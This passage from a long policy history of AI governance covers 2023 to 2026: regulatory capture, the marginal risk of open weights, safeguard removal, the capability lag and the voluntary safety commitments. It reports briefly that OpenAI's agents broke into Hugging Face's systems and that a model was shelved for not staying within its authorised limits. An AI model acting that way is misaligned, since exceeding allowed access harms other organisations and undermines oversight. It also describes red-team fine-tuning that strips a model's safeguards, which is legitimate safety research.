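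The study also provides little evidence about rare disasters, which safety frameworks are chiefly meant to prevent. The nuclear industry is a closer comparison. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the American nuclear operators' own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the support of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice showed the commission its assessment of an operator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. FINRA, the industry body that polices American brokers, also has government backing and is supervised by a federal agency. AI companies in 2023 were also few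 in number, but regulation didn't limit competition between them and they had no comparable regulator.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many supporters of open models thought licensing would be worse than the problem it seemed to solve, which was that nobody could enforce voluntary promises. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), published in AI as Normal Technology.

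They first argued that a licensing law would be hard to enforce. Criminals could ignore it, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so the government would have to monitor more and more computers. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train. They thought licensing would gain a few years at best.

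Licensing would also leave the best models in the hands of a few companies. If thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software may be rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same software. A few developers would also gain great influence over what people may say to chatbots and what opinions they hear from them. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred to have academics, companies and nonprofits build and evaluate state-of-the-art models, with guardrails for open ones.

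Licensing could be both unenforceable and a threat to competition if honest small developers obey the law and dishonest ones ignore it. The objection about falling costs is weaker against a licence that covers only frontier models, because training the newest models was becoming more expensive even as copying the previous year's became cheap. Such a licence would still only gain time, so its value would depend on whether people used that time to prepare defences.

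Kapoor and Narayanan also said that the lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. AI seems prone to this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who know little about a fast-changing technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. Critics also had some reason to be suspicious of the licensing proposal, because the Anderljung paper had six lead authors, of whom two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind.

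Wei and colleagues studied what AI policy specialists feared about regulatory capture. The researchers defined capture as industry influence that leads to bad rules. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees worked in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees said which outcomes they thought companies wanted, looked at a table of ways industries influence policy, and chose those they considered most important in AI.

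Most interviewees feared that rules would be too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this concern applied to AI. One said AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to be building barriers to protect them. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees also did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

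Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting, a method of influencing policy by shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Donations and jobs for former officials came up less often. Some interviewees saw the White House commitments and Anthropic's policy as agenda-setting, because a company that publishes its own safety practices gives lawmakers a ready-made draft. One said that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it would spend nothing more while its competitors caught up. On this view, voluntary commitments can be an early step in shaping the law as well as a substitute for it.

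Seventeen interviews cannot measure how much influence companies had. The researchers found some interviewees through people they knew, and the counts record what experts considered important rather than what changed a law. No rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in America, Britain or the EU, which probably explains why the experts said little about enforcement. But the study makes it hard to treat licensing as the only form that capture might take, because keeping government out can also serve a company's interests.

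A rule can be good for the public even if OpenAI or Microsoft wants it, although participants in the licensing debate often assume otherwise. Platformer argued that not every safety rule is capture, and that some challengers of the largest companies also wanted government to step in. Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring a harmful outcome, and a company's support doesn't show that a rule will cause harm. If a company would profit from a rule, that is a reason to look closely at the rule, but it doesn't prove the rule's other supporters wrong. The R Street Institute uses Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" to explain alliances between groups that profit from a rule and groups that support it on principle. The phrase comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal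 competition.

The motives of people who allege capture deserve the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which in 2023 promised donations to political candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation.

What a rule would do matters more than who supports it. Suppose a required set of tests costs $2 million. A company spending $100 million on training could easily afford them, but a university with $1 million to spend would have to give up. If the rule exempts models below a certain size, the university can continue, and the large company's support is only weak evidence against the rule. If the rule also lets that company choose its own tester, critics can object to that specific provision.

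When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said the country should keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) found this far removed from his 2023 proposal for a licensing agency. His reasons are hard to determine because the political mood had also changed, but his shift fits the interviewees' fear of weak rules better than Stigler's theory that established companies seek strict ones.

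## Measuring the added risk of open weights (2024–2026)

In 2023, people argued over open release and licensing without agreeing on how to measure the danger. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues proposed a common method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They judged the release of weights by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. Kapoor had opposed licensing in 2023, and some of his co-authors worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish and host open models.

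Research on biological weapons shows why the comparison matters. One study found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. But the same information was on the internet, and two studies from early 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information an attacker would need. Kapoor and colleagues added that information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

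### Six steps, applied to software flaws

The method has six steps, which an analyst repeats for each kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on one kind, in which attackers use a model to find software flaws. The ability to find such flaws is what made Tamarack's model dangerous.

1. Name the threat, and say who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to governments.
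2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, some of them free. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this purpose. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because a company can't easily tell a criminal looking for flaws from a maintainer doing the same.
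5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Models can extend the reach of existing security tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep getting the best tools and would use them, and that better models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They noted that malware would need a separate analysis, although people often treat all cyber risks as one.

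Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite result when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people. They judged the marginal risk of open image models considerable and saw few good defences. These models were easy to adapt to depict a particular person, many ran on a laptop or phone, and they had already caused documented harm.

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different danger, including disinformation, phishing and voice-cloning scams. The seven included the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, which was scored on cyberattacks. Six of the seven left their analysis incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong. Kapoor and colleagues thought the debate had been so bitter partly because researchers had covered different steps and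 made different assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method has limits. It covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. It also includes no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether a developer should publish a model.

### The Commerce Department's decision to wait

In an executive order, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report in July 2024, after the consultation that drew 332 comments. The NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being.

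The NTIA also compared the risks of open models with those of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Restrictions would also have had a drawback, because open weights allowed small companies, researchers and nonprofits to take part in AI development. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, decide in advance which signs of danger would matter, and be ready to act on them, if necessary by limiting access to weights.

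Future policy therefore depended on someone collecting the evidence. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements for developers.

The NTIA had in effect put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would put it on developers, who could publish an advanced model only with credible evidence that they had dealt with its risks. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe, and that by the time the harm is clear, nobody can recall the weights. Their rule would prevent some harmful releases that the NTIA's approach allows, but it would also hold back harmless models whose developers can't prove they are safe. How often it did either would depend largely on how strong the evidence had to be.

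### Whether safeguards can survive publication

Publishing a dangerous model is riskier because people can remove its safeguards. They have done so with Llama 2, and thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are now in circulation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone with enough effort can undo the protections on any model. They think developers can only hope to make this harder.

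Casper's co-authors included Seger and four of the researchers behind the marginal-risk framework, so people who had weighed the dangers differently could agree on what remained unsolved. Their paper lists 16 problems in training data, training methods, testing, staged release and tracking models after publication.

The most promising defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left the text unfiltered for one model, and for the others they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

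The filter first searched each document for suspicious keywords. More than 90% of documents passed this search and needed no further review. In the full version, a small AI classifier then read the remaining documents and decided which to exclude. A stricter version excluded every document that the keyword search flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about dual-use biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times better than the other defences compared. However, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training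 text, so a well-funded group could train on much more.

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the dangerous information along with the question. A second safeguard helped with this, but none of the defences held against a combination of different kinds of attack. The models were small, and the test used multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so it is uncertain how well filtering would protect a frontier model.

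OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. The company filtered out hazardous material and cut some biology data by about half, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of filtering matter a great deal, and complain that developers publish too little about theirs for a proper comparison.

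They think filtering works best when it removes an entire scientific field. It works less well for narrow topics or for attitudes such as a readiness to insult people. Whether it can work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Testing a model only as its developer released it can be misleading, because safeguards can fail. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking before OpenAI published it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

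OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget of more than a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's best training methods and kept the resulting models private. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the altered model did better than human experts, while the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer.

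OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes from these results that an attacker could not raise gpt-oss to the "High" level of the company's Preparedness Framework, and that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

In biology, the altered model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on one internal test and worse on the rest. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the altered model scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points above a version of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 that could also search the web. In hacking, extra training helped little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break through any of five simulated computer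 networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of a set of professional hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code in private, but might be noticed doing so on a live system.

This was a more demanding test than counting refusals. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open models the same dangerous training, so they may have underestimated what was already available and probably made gpt-oss look worse than it was. But they used fairly simple tools and a limited set of training examples, and a real attacker might do better. Outsiders helped with the testing and commented on the study, but OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold.

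### A baseline that rises with every release

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. Once gpt-oss was public, the next developer could make the same argument by comparing its own model with gpt-oss.

Suppose experts rate models on a scale where 80 means real help with a serious attack. The best open model scores 60, and developers agree not to publish any model that scores more than five points above the best open model. If five releases in a row each raise the best open score by four points, all of them comply with the agreement, and the fifth reaches 80.

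If four competitors are about to publish similar models, a fifth company's restraint will achieve little. Each of the five can reason this way honestly and correctly, so none holds back. Marginal risk is therefore a better guide for one company's decision than for an industry body or a government, whose rules could restrain all five at once. Even a government may have to accept part of this argument, because its rules may not reach developers in other countries.

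Kapoor and colleagues allowed analysts to use baselines other than the latest open model, including a hypothetical world in which the developer offers the model only through an API. An analyst could also keep comparing new models with those of a fixed year. In the example, the third release would then count as 12 points above the baseline instead of four.

Another remedy is to add a fixed limit. OpenAI's High level was one such limit, and Wallace and colleagues warned that without attention to absolute risk, a series of small steps could make open models dangerous.

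Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the GLM series of open-weight models. It recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative effect of successive releases. It also recommends treating a given ability as dangerous sooner in an open model than in a closed one, because many more people can alter and use the open model.

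However, one of their proposals has a similar weakness. They would give a model the closest scrutiny if it is ahead of the best closed models, standard tests if it is level with them, and lighter checks if it is well behind. As closed models improve, a developer that stays well behind them could publish increasingly dangerous models and still face only light checks. The framework's main protection against this is a set of red lines, levels of danger at which a developer must suspend a release however capable the best closed models are.

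Tse and colleagues also recommend staged release and cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example. Selected security partners tested the model first, more users then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights last. This resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, except that OpenAI published the weights of smaller versions along the way.

### How far behind open models are

In 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by between five and 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026, it reported a lag of four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

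The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber abilities. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tested two Chinese models and estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The better of the two, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got no further than about step 11, roughly as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

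Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, gives a newer cyber figure from October 2026, based on GLM-5.3.

| Published | Abilities measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | Cyber only | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber only | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

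The organisations used different tests and models, so the two cyber figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. But AISI warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

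Open models were also clearly behind closed ones in other hacking tests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

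### What defenders can do with the time

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, as in the Tamarack example, where the maintainers had about half a year. The useful part of that time is shorter than the lag. Suppose software maintainers need a month to get access to the closed model and three months to find and repair the flaws. A six-month lag then leaves their users two months to install the updates, and a four-month lag leaves them no time. A closed developer can lengthen the preparation period by letting maintainers use a model before its general release. Theft of the weights can end it at once.

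Attackers may also need longer than the lag suggests to gain a new ability. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify, so at first they mainly help well-resourced groups. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. Government hackers might therefore gain a new ability within months, and a lone criminal within about a year.

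Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish some fixes in the browser's code before users receive them in an update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A closed model might do the same, but its developer could at least try to stop the attackers.

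These results weaken Kapoor and colleagues' judgement in early 2024 that open models added little to the risk from software flaws. They based it partly on the lack of known successful misuse and partly on the assumption that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Tests still can't show how often criminals use open models in this way, but they do show that models anyone can download can now do work that an attacker would value.

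### The defenders' reply

Supporters of open weights answer that defenders have the same models and can run them without sending anyone their private code. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers too, but many defenders have tight budgets.

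Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

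Hugging Face is a technology company with its own engineers, so its experience is weak evidence of what a hospital could do. But it shows that open models can help in a real emergency, a benefit that a count of dangerous abilities would miss. This is part of the reason the framework's fifth step covers how easily defenders can respond. Tse and colleagues likewise make their limit depend on how well society can cope, so a model too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable the next, once defences have improved.

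That helps with the rising baseline only if defences improve as fast as the models, which is more likely for software flaws than for new pathogens. But filtering has worked best so far in biology, so developers could leave out much of the most dangerous material and still publish a model useful for other work.

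## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments (2023–2026)

A developer that filters its training data or tests a model's worst case usually does so by choice. Under self-regulation, the value of such precautions depends on whether companies maintain them when a competitor is catching up. Since 2023, the largest developers have put many of their intentions in writing, so outsiders can compare these with what the companies do.

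### The promises made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Unlike the White House list of 2023, it included a condition for stopping. Each company promised to:

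- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep the risks below the thresholds;
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

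The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, the South Korean companies Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

Companies chose their own thresholds. An early commentary, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, pointed out that the commitments did not settle where the thresholds should be or whether a company's safeguards were good enough. A company could therefore comply by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years.

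Twelve of the 20 eventually published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Of the other eight, Mistral, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failing to honour the commitment. Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, later co-wrote the Concordia AI framework.

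### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored what the 12 documents required against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework.

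Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its commitments. But a company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall by following existing examples.

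Some of the companies' weakest scores were for things they had promised in Seoul. They had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, yet every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing. OpenAI's framework let its leadership accept whatever risk remained after safeguards. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, which creates the same problem as a marginal-risk baseline that rises with every release.

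xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The final version also left out the specific capability thresholds in xAI's earlier draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. xAI released it without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Google DeepMind's revision allowed it to justify a release on the grounds that the model added little to the risk from competitors' models. Neither company explained why it had weakened these passages.

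### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked more directly whether companies had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find faults, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Apple, the sixteenth, had signed only that July. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

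The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body founded in 2023, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. In the chemical industry, by contrast, members of Responsible Care had been dirtier than non-members. The Forum members' higher scores don't prove that the Forum improved their behaviour, because the companies that joined may already have been working this way.

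Companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none met all three indicators. (The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; its company scores fit the lower figure.) Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a clear arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

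Companies scored highest on marking AI-made sound and images, averaging 92%, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%.

### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than either study. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering topics such as current harms and whistleblower protection. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The companies did worst on what the index calls existential safety, where none scored above a D+.

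Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can build in whatever controls they need. This is a fair point about safeguards specific to a particular use, but it does not explain why Mistral has no safety framework, since it promised one in Seoul and Meta published one while releasing open weights.

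| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The same company can score high in one column and low in the next because the White House promises were much easier to meet than nuclear industry standards. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing companies within a column, but much less useful for judging how safe any company is.

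### What a score can't show

Wang and colleagues' method scores companies on what they disclose. A company that protected its model weights well but, for security reasons, published nothing about how would get no points for that commitment, while one that published a detailed plan and ignored it would get full marks. They acknowledge this limitation, and note that only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that their scores may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate those that do less.

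Public documents are good evidence of some failures, such as a missing framework, the release of Grok 4 without a model card, or a change in wording from "would" to "may". It is much harder to tell from them whether a threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model. Scores also can't show what a promise changed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

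An auditor with access to a company's staff and records could answer more of these questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains that loose wording would still be an obstacle, because people can disagree about whether a company has complied. One remedy, common in finance, is to turn each commitment into specific, testable controls before the review. For example, "We limit access to weights" might become a rule that only 20 named employees can copy the file and that someone checks the access log every week.

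G42 committed to an external audit every year. Anthropic committed to one roughly every year, but its audit would cover whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A company can also withdraw a commitment instead of breaking it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

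Anthropic explained publicly that it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this had not happened. It argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

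Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for external review of those reports. The company presented these as a way to make its decisions more transparent. By 8 July it had revised the policy four more times.

The change was less abrupt than it looked. Stelling and colleagues note that the May 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had made the danger just as great. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

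The Safety Index reviewers were more critical, finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, which they described as moving the goalposts. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates Anthropic's decision, because a company that drops its pledge to pause may still choose to pause. The institute recommended that Anthropic restore the pledge.

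Anthropic's argument is similar to the one about the race between Alder and Birch, but adds that the public may also lose when the more careful company falls out of the lead. Whether Anthropic is right depends on how others would respond to a pause. A company that paused might soon have no influence over the technology, or the pause might alarm governments enough to make them act. No company has tried it, so there is little evidence either way.

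The critics have a stronger argument about the pledge's purpose. A pledge to pause matters most when competitors are racing, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. If the pledge lapses then, outsiders can't rely on it, and competitors lose one reason to hold back. A promise to pause if the others do would keep any company from having to pause alone, but it would work only if they all trusted an inspector to check that the others had paused.

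It is unclear whether the change broke the Seoul commitments, which gave nobody the authority to decide. Companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. But the commitments also allowed them to change their approach if they explained why in public, and Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with an extensive explanation.

### Britain's early access to American models

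Outside testing before release is harder to fake than a written policy. AISI, the British institute that measured the gap between open and closed models, had become one of the main testers. American companies gave it early access voluntarily, but this arrangement faltered in September 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, without giving it to AISI first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing for one of its models. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

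*Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an article on the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had denied Britain access to a new AI model. Some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold it, so the company may not have been backing out of a voluntary arrangement by its own choice, as it first appeared. Anthropic declined to comment, although it had said a week earlier that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad.

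Later in the month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. But an American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", which would include Mythos 5.1.

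In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC states as fact that the American request had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

That is the most likely explanation, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed it in these reports. It also doesn't easily explain why AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in the same weeks that AISI was denied Mythos 5.1. American agencies may have finished testing Astra sooner, since the reported policy was about who tested first, or the US government may have treated the two models differently.

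If the American request was the cause, the episode is poor evidence that companies abandon voluntary testing when it suits them. It does show that AISI's access depended on the developer and the developer's own government, neither of which Britain could compel. An American company could also leave out a British institute without breaking the Seoul commitments, which mention testing by independent evaluators, home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate".

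### What the companies did without being forced

Before 2023 no major developer had published a policy for catastrophic risks, and by the end of 2025 there were 12 such policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers could require companies to publish and follow them partly because some companies had already shown that it was possible.

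Outside testing also became more common. The Safety Index is severe overall but praises OpenAI's external tests and broad risk assessment, Anthropic's published instructions for its models, and Meta's rewards for people who report catastrophic flaws. These practices give outsiders information they would otherwise lack. They are also cheaper than delaying a product, so they are weaker evidence of what a company will do when safety is expensive.

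Some evidence about that emerged in the summer of 2026, after the index had stopped collecting information on 3 June. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

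Each of these decisions slowed the company in a race with its competitors, and shelving a finished model is hard to reconcile with Russell's claim that companies will release systems they know to be unsafe. But the companies paused training after models had got into other organisations' systems, whereas the 2023 and 2024 pledges were supposed to stop a company before its safeguards failed. The companies also judged for themselves when it was safe to resume.

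## American state laws, from SB 1047 to private auditors (2024–2026)

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to set binding rules for AI developers at a time when companies were making voluntary promises and Congress had passed no rules for frontier AI. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and it applied to any developer doing business in California. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage.

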